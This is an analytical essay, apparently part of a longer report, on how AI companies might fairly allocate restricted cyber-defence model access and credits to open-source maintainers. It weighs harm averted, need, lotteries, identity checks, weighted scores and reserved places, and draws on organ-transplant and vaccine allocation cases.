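Maintainers with few resources often serve rich users. Linux Stans' *11 of 23 Core Open Source Projects* (2026) describes how Paul Eggert, a lecturer at the University of California, Los Angeles, maintains the world's time zone database in his spare time. At least four billion phones read it. Helping Eggert would help almost everyone, including the companies that sell the phones, which could easily pay for his tools. Their ability to pay is a good reason to charge them, but it doesn't justify delaying Eggert's access.

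### How many maintainers are unpaid or alone

The Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source infrastructure, surveyed 536 people in spring 2024. *What open source maintainers shared with us* (Swillus, 2024) reports that 33% weren't paid for their maintenance work but wanted to be, about 30% were paid too little to live on, and about 31% worked on their projects alone. The agency ran the survey to design a fellowship for maintainers, so people who wanted money may have been more likely to answer.

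Tidelift, a company that pays maintainers on behalf of business customers, surveyed more than 400 maintainers in mid-2024 and reported the result in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work*. That 60% consisted of 44% who would have liked some money and 16% who were content to stay unpaid, according to Help Net Security's *Paid open-source maintainers spend more time on security*. The share who said they received nothing fell to 47% when a question let respondents choose several sources of income.

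These figures predate restricted models, and we can't tell from them which maintainers are poor. More than half of the Sovereign Tech respondents had over ten years' experience as software engineers, so many of the unpaid ones probably earn a good salary elsewhere but lack time for the project. An allocator should therefore ask how many hours and how much security help a project has, not what its maintainer earns.

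The maintainers with the least time to spare may not be those on the smallest projects. Zorz (2026), in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*, reports on a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers judged that almost a third of incoming code changes were poor or AI-generated, compared with about a quarter across all projects. Maintainers of the larger projects also reported the fastest growth in submissions, and their main worry was burnout, while maintainers of smaller projects worried most about code quality.

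Belonging to a foundation doesn't show how well resourced a project is either. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, whose projects run on volunteers and sponsorship, took in about $2.4 million (Zorz, 2026, *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*). An allocator who gave every foundation project the same score for resources would badly misjudge some of them.

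A better measure might come from each project's own records. In October 2026 a Reddit user took 23 projects that phones, browsers and servers rely on and counted the people who had made at least ten changes to each one in the past year. Linux Stans reports that eleven of the projects had only one or two such people, and that eight showed no support from the four public funding sources the user checked. The method is rough, because it misses people who mostly review other people's changes, as well as the employers and private sponsors that some maintainers have. But anyone can repeat it, and volunteers don't have to fill in forms about how badly off they are.

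One of the eleven is xz, a compression tool found on almost every Linux server. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, told users in 2022 that it was an unpaid hobby and that his mental health limited what he could do. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan was sending helpful patches, and Collin gradually gave him more control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released versions with a hidden way into Linux servers, which a Microsoft engineer noticed by chance before most systems had installed them. Collin is now the only regular contributor again, and the Reddit user found no new funding since the attack. The case is good evidence that an exhausted maintainer can put everyone who relies on the software at risk, but weaker evidence for giving such maintainers a restricted model. A model might have spotted the hidden code, but it couldn't have shared the work with Collin as a trustworthy colleague would.

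### Daybreak for Frontline Defenders

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), announced on 3 September, is the largest scheme that gives priority to need. It commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support to defenders with limited resources. OpenAI wants them to use the access within six months of the announcement. The priority groups are water and electricity providers, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with little security capacity. OpenAI says it is starting "where the gap is greatest", which is close to the principle of giving priority to the worst off.

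The scheme starts in the United States. As a way of protecting Americans, that makes sense for water companies, whose customers are local, but much less sense for maintainers. Collin lives in Finland, and a flaw in xz would expose servers in Ohio just as it would in Helsinki. Making foreign maintainers wait would leave Americans less safe too. OpenAI planned to extend the scheme to partner countries within weeks, and on 23 September it offered Daybreak to Ukraine's government to help protect civilian infrastructure. That offer was for government teams and didn't mention independent maintainers.

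Maintainers can apply, but they have little idea of their chances. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says an expression of interest doesn't guarantee eligibility, funding, model access or a timetable. According to The Drop Times' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* (2026), OpenAI hadn't published detailed criteria for judging independent projects. A volunteer can't tell whether a project with two maintainers and a million users would rank above or below a small-town bank.

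The value of the billion dollars is also hard to judge. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*, the money takes the form of credits, access and training, and OpenAI gave no list price to measure the discount against. The credits don't remove the limits on individuals, who still couldn't apply for Daybreak Red at the end of November.

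In the announcement, OpenAI doesn't say how much of the money is for maintainers or name any open-source project that has received any. It gives more detail about its help for water systems. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with access and technical help, and it says that teams used this support to check their code and develop patches. If maintainers got 1% of the $1 billion, they would have $10 million in credits. That is nearly as much as the $12.5 million that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others gave to help open-source projects cope with security work, according to It's FOSS's *AI Companies Put $12.5M Into Open Source Security*.

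Most of the help that maintainers are known to have received has taken other forms. *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* (Moon, 2026) covered the June launch of Patch the Planet, in which OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits offer projects expert-reviewed findings and help with patches. The GitHub and Microsoft pilot also provided checked reports. Direct pay is rarer. About 60% of respondents to the Sovereign Tech survey, some 320 people, were interested in a fellowship, but the programme directly paid six maintainers in 2025, according to Sovereign Tech Agency's *The Sovereign Tech Fellowship*.

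The six-month target risks giving maintainers credits they can't use in time, just as COVAX recipients turned down doses they couldn't use in time. A volunteer who gets credits in January and has one free evening a week may have barely started using them by March. OpenAI could reduce this risk by giving maintainers longer to spend their credits or letting a foundation's security team spend them on their behalf.

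### Need above a threshold

The obvious objection to ranking by need is that it ignores whether a project matters. Many maintainers work alone and unpaid because nobody else uses their software. If an allocator started with the projects that had the least money and the fewest people, most places would go to abandoned experiments and student exercises, and almost nobody would be safer.

Defenders of priority can reply that projects should be ranked by need only if they pass a threshold of criticality. The National Academies proposed something similar, using risk and occupation to choose the phases and the vulnerability index to decide who came first within each phase. Under this rule, the abandoned experiments would not be ranked, and a famous project with a paid security team couldn't displace an equally critical one with none.

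The choice then depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose C, the small plugin, has one unpaid maintainer, which makes it needier than B with its two. If projects must have at least a million users, C's half a million are too few and B goes first. If the threshold is 250,000, C goes first. Access for C would spare 40,000 people and access for B 150,000, so lowering the threshold would leave 110,000 more people unprotected. A threshold of 250,000 also treats a project with 260,000 users the same as one with 40 million.

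An allocator could avoid some of this by considering maintainers' need only when the estimates of harm averted are too close to separate. If the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, A's 80,000 and B's 150,000 are effectively tied, and B should go first because it has only two maintainers. C's 40,000 is too far below B's figure for its maintainer's need to outweigh the difference. This rule gives volunteers less than many would want, but it limits how many people an allocator can leave unprotected for the sake of fairness to maintainers. It favours volunteers most often where the data are poor, as they usually are in open source.

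## Opening access to every verified defender

Ranking maintainers by harm averted or by need makes most sense when admitting one means excluding another, which is seldom true of access to an AI model. A company could therefore admit everyone who meets a set threshold of trust and ration only what is still scarce, such as free computing.

The best argument for opening access to every verified defender is that ranking them takes time. Suppose 600 maintainers apply and a company's reviewers have a total of 200 hours a week. If each identity check takes ten minutes, the reviewers will finish in half a week. If they spend five hours estimating the harm each applicant would avert, they will need 15 weeks, and the average wait will be more than seven weeks even if they admit people as they go. If the head start is six months, the average applicant will spend over a quarter of it waiting. A rougher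 ranking would be quicker, but it would put more people in the wrong order.

### OpenAI's case for broad access

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), published a week after Project Glasswing began, argues for a threshold. OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, to determine who gets more capable models, and it planned to automate the process over time. The company did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It was then expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, while Glasswing had about fifty organisations.

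Under this approach, the checks get stricter as the model gets more powerful, but applicants aren't ranked against each other. Similarly, a lorry driver has to pass a harder test than a car driver but doesn't compete with other drivers for the licence.

OpenAI has never relied on a threshold alone. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), its plan from the same month, rejected both unrestricted release and limiting the best models to a few selected organisations. But the company also promised to prioritise firms whose work protects thousands or millions of other users, starting with the financial sector. Access levels depended on "defensive impact" as well as trust, so a two-person project could pass every test of trust and still get access later than a bank.

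### The R Street critique

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes all access tiers. It argues that tiers let companies or officials pick winners, and that small defenders usually lose because large firms can pay for lawyers, lobbyists and public relations staff to win favour. Many of Glasswing's early members were also in the first group to get OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. R Street would let the market decide who gets the best tools. That would remove the selection committee, but it wouldn't obviously help volunteers, who have the least money to spend.

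R Street also argues that tiers don't keep attackers from finding flaws. It cites tests by the security startup Aisle, which took code where Claude Mythos Preview had found well-known flaws and ran cheap, publicly downloadable models on it. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, detected a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. If attackers can already do this, refusing honest maintainers the restricted model only slows repairs.

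The tests are weaker evidence than they look, because Aisle gave the models the relevant code. Finding a flaw in a marked passage is much easier than finding it somewhere in an entire operating system. R Street Institute itself reports that on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and the publicly available Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%.

R Street's two arguments are also in tension. If cheap models are nearly as good as the restricted one, a volunteer without it isn't missing much. Being left out is a serious loss if the restricted model is far better, but then attackers also have more to gain from getting in. The case for opening access is strongest when a model helps defenders much more than attackers. R Street gives the example of a bank that can scan private code that attackers can't see, an advantage open-source maintainers don't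 have.

### Lotteries and queues

A company that admits everyone who passes the checks may still not have enough of everything for all of them. If 600 maintainers qualify and the company has free credits for 150, it has to choose. It can treat them alike by holding a lottery or serving whoever comes first.

A lottery would give each maintainer a 25% chance. In *Fairness* (1990), the philosopher John Broome argued that when people have equal claims to something only some can have, an equal chance partly satisfies the claims of those who lose. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel noted that lotteries are also hard to corrupt and require little information about entrants. Lobbying can't influence an honest draw, which matters because organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic.

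The drawback of a lottery is that it ignores differences the allocator knows about. Drawing one of projects A, B and C at random would spare 90,000 people on average, 60,000 fewer than choosing B. That is a large loss to accept for fairness between maintainers if the estimates are good, but the real loss could be close to zero if they are little better than guesses.

First come, first served also requires little information and lets a company hand out credits immediately instead of waiting for a draw. In medicine, it also lets doctors continue treatment they have already started. Some people think queues are fair because time is more equally spread than money, though a volunteer with a job and small children has much less spare time than a firm with an employee who watches for announcements. The opening time can also put applicants in other time zones at a disadvantage, since 9 a.m. in San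 Francisco in December is 2 a.m. in Tokyo.

### Who gained during Covid-19

Washington, D.C., tried both methods for vaccine appointments. In January 2021 the city opened booking, online and by phone, to people aged 65 and over, first come, first served. Residents of Ward 3, which is wealthy and mostly white, booked far more of the early appointments than residents of Ward 8, which is poorer and mostly Black and had suffered many more deaths. The city then set aside appointments for the worst-affected areas. In March it switched to pre-registration, with a random draw within priority groups.

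The queue probably wasn't the only cause of the gap, since Ward 3 has more older residents and some people in Ward 8 may have been more reluctant to get a vaccine. But the rule clearly favored people with a fast connection and time to keep refreshing a web page. In Los Angeles, wealthier residents were passing around booking codes that the state had meant for Black and Latino communities, according to the Los Angeles Times.

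The best evidence on lotteries comes from Evusheld, an antibody drug that protected people with weak immune systems. A hospital system based in Pittsburgh allocated 450 doses by lottery among 10,834 eligible patients (McCreary et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2023). The hospitals gave people from disadvantaged neighbourhoods double the odds, and those patients won 29.1% of the doses. In simulated lotteries without the extra weight, they won 16.6%, the same as their share of the eligible patients.

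An ordinary lottery doesn't favour richer entrants, but it doesn't make up for earlier disadvantages either. If most applicants work for large companies, most winners will too. Winning also doesn't guarantee any benefit. Most of the patients who won a dose of Evusheld never received it, and Black winners were much less likely to receive it than white winners.

For AI credits, a company could accept applications for several weeks and then draw recipients at random, so that nobody gains by hearing about the credits first. The order of applicants hardly matters when the queue is short. For example, if Anthropic meets its two-day target for Defense Access, a maintainer who applies a week late is delayed by only a week.

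### Who fails the checks

The checks for a "verified defender" mostly establish who a person is and how they sign in, rather than their character. The table compares the two companies' requirements for individuals, based on rules from late November and early December 2026.

| Requirement | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A paid plan or a billed API account | An eligible paid plan |
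| Identity | A physical government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | A government ID and further identity checks |
| Sign-in | Multi-factor sign-in, which must resist phishing from 15 December | A physical security key and a second secure method |
| Data | Anthropic retains it | No exemption from retention by default |

From 15 December, Anthropic will require a sign-in method that a fake website can't capture, such as a passkey, and will stop accepting long-lived API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach a model. A volunteer who runs an automatic nightly scan may need to rebuild it to use temporary credentials. That is good security practice, but it takes time the volunteer could spend on repairs.

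OpenAI is already stricter about sign-in. A passkey on a phone doesn't count as the required key, so a maintainer has to buy a separate device. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account for good. Applicants must also be at least 18, which rules out younger maintainers however good their code is.

Data retention can conflict with the embargoes used in security work. A maintainer may have promised not to share a flaw with outsiders, but checking it with the model puts a copy on a company's servers before a patch exists. Anthropic also requires human review of automated safety flags by default, so an employee might read about the flaw. Some organisations are exempt from retention, but Anthropic offers individuals no equivalent. The maintainer may have to ask everyone in the embargo for permission first, or do without the model.

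Some requirements have more to do with legal form than trust. An established security firm can support its application for Red Team Access with a single recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued vulnerability. A volunteer with twenty such credits can't apply, because Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access. A consistent threshold would let the volunteer use the same proof, even if it also required stronger security on their computer.

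**Pseudonymous maintainers.** Many open-source programmers use pseudonyms, and they can usually keep doing so because verification doesn't make their legal names public. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the identity firm Persona holds the documents, and Anthropic shares them with no one else unless the law requires it. Verification still excludes people who can't risk any record of their identity, such as someone who writes software for evading censorship and fears their own government.

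A company could instead ask maintainers to prove that they control a project, for instance by sending them a code to post in the project's repository. This is better evidence that somebody is a maintainer than a passport is. But Jia Tan, who planted the backdoor in xz, could have passed that test after two years of helpful patches.

**Maintainers in unsupported countries.** Neither company offers its programme everywhere. Anthropic also bars organisations that are more than 50% owned by companies based in unsupported regions such as China, wherever they operate. One reason Anthropic gave in October for refusing organisations was the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or force an organisation to hand over access. An honest maintainer can't do much about either risk. Engineers at Chinese companies work on the Linux kernel, and refusing them a model leaves their mistakes in servers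 everywhere, including American ones.

Governments can also change overnight who counts as acceptable. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend its newest models in June barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). Access to the public model, Fable 5, returned about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). Under such an order, a threshold based on identity would exclude most of the world's maintainers.

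An informal team of three volunteers who share a project is neither an individual nor an organisation with a business registration number. Each volunteer can apply to Anthropic separately, but individual access covers only the person who applied, so the team needs three identity checks and three paid accounts. At OpenAI it also needs three security keys. Subsidies could cover the cost, but they wouldn't give the team a legal identity. A foundation that already handles the project's money might apply on the team's behalf if it is willing to take responsibility for how the volunteers use the model.

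### What identity checks buy

Companies can reply that these burdens make users accountable. Someone who has shown a passport has more to lose from misusing a model and can't get around a ban by signing up with a new email address. Stored records let investigators reconstruct what happened. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check links an account to a real person, while the security key makes the account harder to steal. The key also protects maintainers, whose verified accounts are obvious targets.

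The reply is plausible, especially for casual misuse. It is less convincing for governments, which can issue genuine passports in false names, and for criminals who pay someone else to verify. Verification can also fail by accident. By mid-November, OpenAI had removed Blue access from some individuals because of a technical fault in its verification process, and asked them to verify again.

The checks are worthwhile if stopping malicious users prevents more harm than turning away honest ones causes. Suppose 10,000 people want access and 20 of them are malicious. If the checks stop 15 malicious applicants but also turn away 1,000 honest ones, they break even only if each malicious user would have done as much damage as about 67 honest users would have prevented. That could easily be true for a model that writes working exploits, and false for one that only sorts bug reports. If the checks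 turned away only 100 honest applicants, the figure would fall to about seven.

Neither company's access rules give the numbers needed for this calculation. A company could get some of them by paying testers to apply with borrowed or forged identities, then publish how many succeed. It could also report how many banned users came back, how often investigators traced misuse to a real person, and how many maintainers abandoned their applications and why. OpenAI has a natural experiment on account theft, because individuals had to adopt security keys by 1 October while organisations followed separate rules. If thefts fell among individuals but not organisations, that would be fairly good evidence that the keys work, though it would tell us much less about the passports.

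## Combining principles with weighted scores and reserved places

Used alone, each principle considered so far leads to results that most people would reject. Ranking by harm averted keeps small projects like C waiting, ranking by need favours abandoned experiments, and a lottery makes no use of what the allocator knows about each project. Anyone who rejects all three results holds more than one principle and must be willing to trade one against another.

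They also give need a weight in that trade, even if they have never written it down. Suppose an allocator would put C's unpaid maintainer ahead of a project that would spare 1,000 more people, but not ahead of B, which would spare 110,000 more. The allocator then treats the maintainer's need as equal to sparing somewhere between 1,000 and 110,000 people. If the weight stays unwritten, two reviewers can apply very different weights to similar applicants and never find out. Someone who counts only averted harm would set the weight at zero, but writing that down would at least let maintainers argue with it.

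Putting the principles in a strict order still involves trade-offs between them, as the old US system for allocating donor lungs shows. *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report* (Weiss and Hawkins, 2024) describes the earlier rules of the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national policy. OPTN sorted patients into groups, such as people with the donor's exact blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and used their medical scores only to rank them within each group. At the boundary, one or two miles counted for more than any difference in health, so a dying patient 251 nautical miles away could lose the lungs to a much healthier one at 249.

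### How the lung score works

Since 9 March 2023, OPTN has ranked all patients who could receive a particular donor's lungs by the lung Composite Allocation Score, which combines eight criteria. OPTN rates each patient from 0 to 100% on each criterion, multiplies each rating by the criterion's weight, and adds the results to get a score out of 100.

The table compares the original weights, from OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, with those in force since May 2026, from OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*.

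| Criterion | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 | Who gets the most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 25 | 23.61 | Patients likely to die soonest without a transplant |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 23.61 | Patients likely to live longest over the next five years |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 | Type O, who can only receive type O lungs |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 | Patients whose immune systems would reject most donors' lungs |
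| Height | 5 | 4.72 | Patients too short or too tall for most donors' lungs |
| Age | 20 | 18.89 | Patients who joined the list before they were 18 |
| Past donation | 5 | 4.72 | Patients who once donated an organ while alive |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15.00 | Patients whose hospital is close to the donor's |

The rating scales matter as much as the weights. Urgency points depend on how many days a patient can expect to live in the next year without a transplant, and they rise faster as that number falls. A patient expected to live 300 days gets 0.8 points, one expected to live 200 gets 3.2, and one expected to live 100 gets 9.2. The survival scale is linear, so each extra day of expected life after the transplant adds the same number of points.

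One of the guide's worked examples is a 69-year-old who is expected to live 200 days without a transplant and whose hospital is 260 nautical miles from the donor's. The patient scores 40.7 points, of which 16.4 are for expected survival and 12.9 for distance. Having once donated an organ adds 4.7 points, more than the 3.2 for being at risk of dying within the year. Some people will find that outrageous and others a fair reward, but anyone can see it in the formula.

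A large weight doesn't guarantee that a criterion has much influence. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that just over half of adult candidates at the end of 2024 had an expected survival of between 1,360 and 1,485 days. Under the current weights, moving from one end of that range to the other changes a candidate's score by only 1.6 points. Being 1,000 nautical miles from the donor instead of 400 lowers it by nine points. Distance can therefore affect who comes first more than survival does, although its weight is much smaller.

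### Choosing the weights and changing them

Valapour describes how OPTN began with several rounds of revealed preference analysis, which infers how much people care about each factor from their choices. These rounds gave 15% of the score to the three biological criteria and 20% to age and past donation. The latter share rose to 25% in the final policy. Researchers simulated different weights for urgency, survival and distance to show the lung committee their effects. According to Cleveland Clinic, the transplant rate rose most when distance had a weight of 10% and urgency and survival counted equally. OPTN adopted those proportions. Simulations can predict how many transplants each set of weights will produce, but people still have to decide how much priority a child should get over an adult.

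The results have been good, though not all of the improvement can be attributed to the score. Weiss and Hawkins found that transplants rose from 281 per 100 patient-years (100 years of combined waiting time) in the year before the change to 327 in the year after. By the same measure, deaths and removals of patients who had become too sick fell from 24 to 17. Survival six months after the operation was unchanged, according to OPTN's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*.

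The adult transplant rate reached a record 351.7 in 2024, but Valapour and colleagues found that there were also more donors, which would probably have raised the rate under any rules. Deaths on the adult waiting list fell to 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 and then rose to 16.2, an increase the researchers think may be temporary. They also found a possible flaw in the height scale. Adults shorter than 150 cm get so many points that they now receive transplants faster than adults between 150 and 160 cm, who had the highest death rate of any height group.

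The share of lungs that traveled 500 miles or more also rose, from under 15% to over half. In October 2025 a federal analysis linked the new score to a rise in organs offered outside the official order. A month later, OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight of distance from 10 to 15 and cut every other weight by about 5.6% to make room.

The lung committee was uneasy about the change because out-of-order offers were already falling. According to OPTN minutes (2025), the committee voted nine to none, with three abstentions, that this was the most responsible version if the board insisted on acting. Its modelling had linked weights above 15% to more deaths on the waiting list. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the board used emergency powers to act without the usual prior public comment. The change expires after twelve months unless the board makes it permanent.

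Moving five points changed the rankings substantially. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) reports a simulation using data on 3,917 candidates. Of those who ranked in the top ten for a donor's lungs under the old weights, 23.9% dropped out under the new ones. Patients with type O blood lost more priority than others.

AI companies could be tempted by convenience in the same way, because a bank with a compliance department is easier to vet than three volunteers. If ease of vetting counts, giving it a written weight would at least let applicants see how much it counts.

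### A composite score for software projects

A score for maintainers could combine harm averted, lack of resources, ability to use the tool and waiting time. The Open Source Security Foundation's criticality score already combines several measures, but it ranks projects by importance and leaves out need. In the invented example below, the harm rating is the number of people spared harm as a percentage of 200,000, so A's 80,000 becomes 40%. The other ratings are rough judgements.

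| Criterion | Weight | A (browser) | B (compression library) | C (plugin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 50 | 40% | 75% | 20% |
| Lack of resources | 20 | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Ability to use the tool | 20 | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Waiting time | 10 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| **Score** | **100** | **42** | **69.5** | **44** |

If there are two places, B and C get them. If the allocator then moves five points from lack of resources (now 15) to ability (now 25), A's score rises to 47, C's falls to 41, and B still leads with 68.5. A gets the second place instead of C, which spares 40,000 more people from harm. Few people could say from intuition alone whether lack of resources should count for 20 points or 15.

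The allocator can also reverse the order by changing a scale, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose a huge project applies, and the allocator stretches the harm scale so that 800,000 people count as 100%. Under the second set of weights, A now scores 32 and C 33.5, so C is ahead again, although neither project has changed. An allocator should therefore fix the scales before seeing who applies.

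Ability and lack of resources already affect the estimate of harm averted, so giving them separate points partly counts them twice. Counting ability twice may be sensible if the harm estimates are poor, because it is much easier for a reviewer to check whether a team has handled security reports before than to predict how many attacks it will prevent. If the estimates are good, the weight for ability should be close to zero, and the weight for lack of resources should reflect only fairness to maintainers.

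Waiting time serves a different purpose, which is to stop a project from losing to newcomers forever. It should count from the date a project first qualified, if the allocator can establish that date, because counting from the application date rewards maintainers who happened to hear about the programme early.

### False precision and the Stanford formula

The most serious objection to these scores is that they make guesses look like measurements. A committee that calls two projects "about equally deserving" is clearly making a judgement, but a score of 44 against 42 seems to settle the matter, even though a different guess about C's ability would have reversed the order. The official weight for urgency in the lung score is 23.6111. The four decimal places come from multiplying 25 by 85/90 to make room for the extra points for distance, not from measuring the moral importance of urgency that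 precisely.

A formula can produce bad results, as Stanford's hospitals found in December 2020 when they used one to decide which staff would get the first 5,000 doses of COVID-19 vaccine. The list included only seven of the more than 1,300 residents and fellows (doctors still in training), many of whom treated COVID-19 patients every day. It also included some senior staff who were working from home.

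MIT Technology Review obtained the formula and found a simple set of rules that gave points for age, for infection rates in a person's job and department, and for categories in state guidelines. Most residents were too young to gain much from the age points. ProPublica reported that they also had no fixed department for the formula to use, because they rotate through the hospital. Stanford's leaders at first blamed the algorithm, then apologised and changed the plan within days.

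Almost any resident could have spotted the formula's flaw, but residents hadn't seen the formula before Stanford used it. Once it leaked, outsiders worked out within days what had probably gone wrong. That would have been much harder if a committee had passed over the same doctors after a private discussion. The case therefore counts against trusting an untested formula and supports publishing formulas early. An allocator could run its draft score on a few dozen well-known projects and show maintainers the results before admitting anyone.

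Publishing the criteria lets applicants adapt to them. If being unfunded is worth 20 points, a maintainer may put off accepting a small grant until after the decision. But volunteers depend on published criteria, while firms with lobbyists will try to find out what a company wants even if it publishes nothing.

A published score can still be more precise than its weights and estimates justify. The simplest remedy is to recalculate it with every set of weights and estimates that a reasonable person might choose. In the example, B comes first in every version tried here, so it should get a place. The order of A and C changes between versions, so the allocator should treat them as tied and choose between them another way, such as by lottery.

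### Correcting a blood-type error and a race adjustment

The usual reply to the charge of false precision is that people can check and correct a published formula. The US transplant system has made two important corrections, one much faster than the other.

The first was to the lung score. People with type O blood can receive only type O lungs, but anyone can receive lungs from a type O donor, so type O patients face more competition for fewer lungs. The 2023 score gave them only about half a point for this. Simulations had suggested that they would do well enough, but the simulations left out the screening that removes patients whose blood type doesn't match the donor's, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

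OPTN's planned three-month review showed that transplants for type O patients had fallen. OPTN found the modelling error in July and raised type O to 5 points on 27 September, less than seven months after the score came into use. The number of transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6% in the next three months, and Weiss and Hawkins found that these patients' transplant rate returned to about its old level.

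Some patients still missed a transplant because of the delay. OPTN estimated that type O patients had received about 35 fewer transplants than expected in the first three months, while a University of Colorado team estimated that the error had led to 138 fewer in total, as Medical Xpress (2024) reported. The correction was also incomplete. In May 2025, about 14.5% of type O donors' organs were still going to patients with other blood types, according to OPTN (2025). A year later, giving distance more weight reduced type O patients' points from 5 to 4.72.

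The kidney error lasted far longer. Patients in the United States earn priority for a kidney partly through waiting time, which starts when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, on a scale where healthy adults usually score above 90. Laboratories estimated kidney function from a blood test, and a widely used equation from 2009 raised the result by about 16% if the patient was Black. The equation included this increase because Black participants in the data behind it had higher average levels of the substance the test measures. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 therefore got about 21 and couldn't start earning waiting time, while a white patient with the same blood test could.

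OPTN banned the adjustment in 2022. In January 2023 it told hospitals to find the Black patients on their lists who had lost waiting time and to backdate their records. By mid-March 2024, hospitals had done this for more than 14,300 people, who gained an average of two years, according to the Associated Press. The correction came too late for many others, including those who had died while waiting.

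OPTN fixed the lung score in months but the kidney formula only after more than a decade, although both formulas were public. The main difference was that OPTN had scheduled a check of the lung score's results by blood type. The kidney adjustment was also harder to notice because it was in a laboratory equation that supplied data to the system, not in the allocation rules. An AI company could make a similar mistake if it estimated a project's users from download counts that missed copies included in other programs. The ranking would then be wrong even if the weights were fair.

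### Reserving places for unfunded maintainers

An allocator can also protect a group without adding points for disadvantage, by using a reserve, which is a share of places set aside for that group. California, for example, reserved vaccine doses for its most disadvantaged areas. *Fair Allocation of Vaccines, Ventilators and Antiviral Treatments* (2020), by the economists Parag Pathak, Tayfun Sönmez, Utku Ünver and Bumin Yenmez, argues that reserves handle conflicting values better than a single score, which has to convert urgency, need and past service into the same points. With reserves, planners can divide the supply into categories and rank people differently in each, for instance by danger of death in one and by lottery in another.

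Allocators can easily overlook that the effect of reserving places depends on whether they fill the reserved or the open places first. Suppose a programme has ten places and reserves three for unfunded maintainers. Five unfunded maintainers apply, ranked 3rd, 6th, 11th, 14th and 17th overall.

If the allocator fills the seven open seats first, they go to the applicants ranked 1st to 7th, including two unfunded maintainers. The three reserved seats then go to the other three unfunded maintainers, so all five get in. If the allocator fills the reserved seats first, they go to the unfunded maintainers ranked 3rd, 6th and 11th. The open seats then go to the seven highest-ranked remaining applicants, none of whom is unfunded, so only three unfunded maintainers get in.

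| Rule | Ranks admitted | Unfunded maintainers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1–10 | 2 |
| Reserved seats first | 1–9 and 11 | 3 |
| Open seats first | 1–7, 11, 14 and 17 | 5 |

Filling the reserved places first adds only one unfunded maintainer, because two who would have got in anyway take reserved places they didn't need. A programme could therefore announce that 30% of its places were for volunteers and still admit almost the same people.

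For years, Boston set aside half the seats at each school for children who lived within walking distance, but filled those seats first. Sönmez, Pathak and two colleagues found that the policy had almost no effect compared with having no reserve. The US government changed the order for its H-1B work visas in 2019. It had been filling the 20,000 visas reserved for people with advanced American degrees before the 65,000 open ones. It estimated that reversing the order would admit up to 5,340 more of these graduates a year with the same total number of visas.

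Reserving places for one group still means turning away applicants from another. If applicants are ranked by harm averted and the open seats are filled first, the reserved seats might go to those ranked 11th, 14th and 17th instead of those ranked 8th, 9th and 10th, who would have prevented more harm. The difference could be trivial or enormous, and the allocator should work it out before choosing the size of the reserve. A reserve also needs a definition of "unfunded", and someone who receives $500 a year in donations may fall just outside it.

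The right order depends on the purpose of the reserve. An allocator who only wants to guarantee places for at least three unfunded maintainers should fill the reserved seats first. An allocator who thinks the ranking places volunteers too low, perhaps because volunteers have no data on who uses their software, should fill the open seats first. The published rules need to specify the order, because "three of ten seats reserved" could mean either.

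## Making the decision procedure fair

Even if an allocator publishes every weight, scale and reserve, some maintainers may still think the weights are wrong. More data won't always settle the disagreement, because even people with nothing to gain disagree about how to ration.

Norman Daniels described several of these disagreements in *Four Unsolved Rationing Problems* (1994). Most people give the worst off some priority but not absolute priority, and most think that many small benefits can sometimes outweigh a few large ones. Nobody has found a principle that determines how much priority the worst off should get, or when small benefits should outweigh large ones. Suppose a flaw in one project would expose ten million email addresses, and a flaw in another would delay treatment for a thousand hospital patients. Researchers could estimate how likely each attack is, but not how many leaked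 addresses are as bad as one delayed treatment. Experts disagree too, as the lung committee and the board of the US transplant network did over how much distance should count.

People also disagree about who counts as a defender. An American company may think first of the firms that run American infrastructure, while someone in a small country may think of their own government's security agency.

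If no ranking can win everyone's agreement, maintainers who lose out need another reason to accept the result. The best is that the allocator decided fairly, meaning those maintainers could read the reasons for the decision, challenge them, and expect the same treatment as everyone else.

### The Seattle dialysis committee

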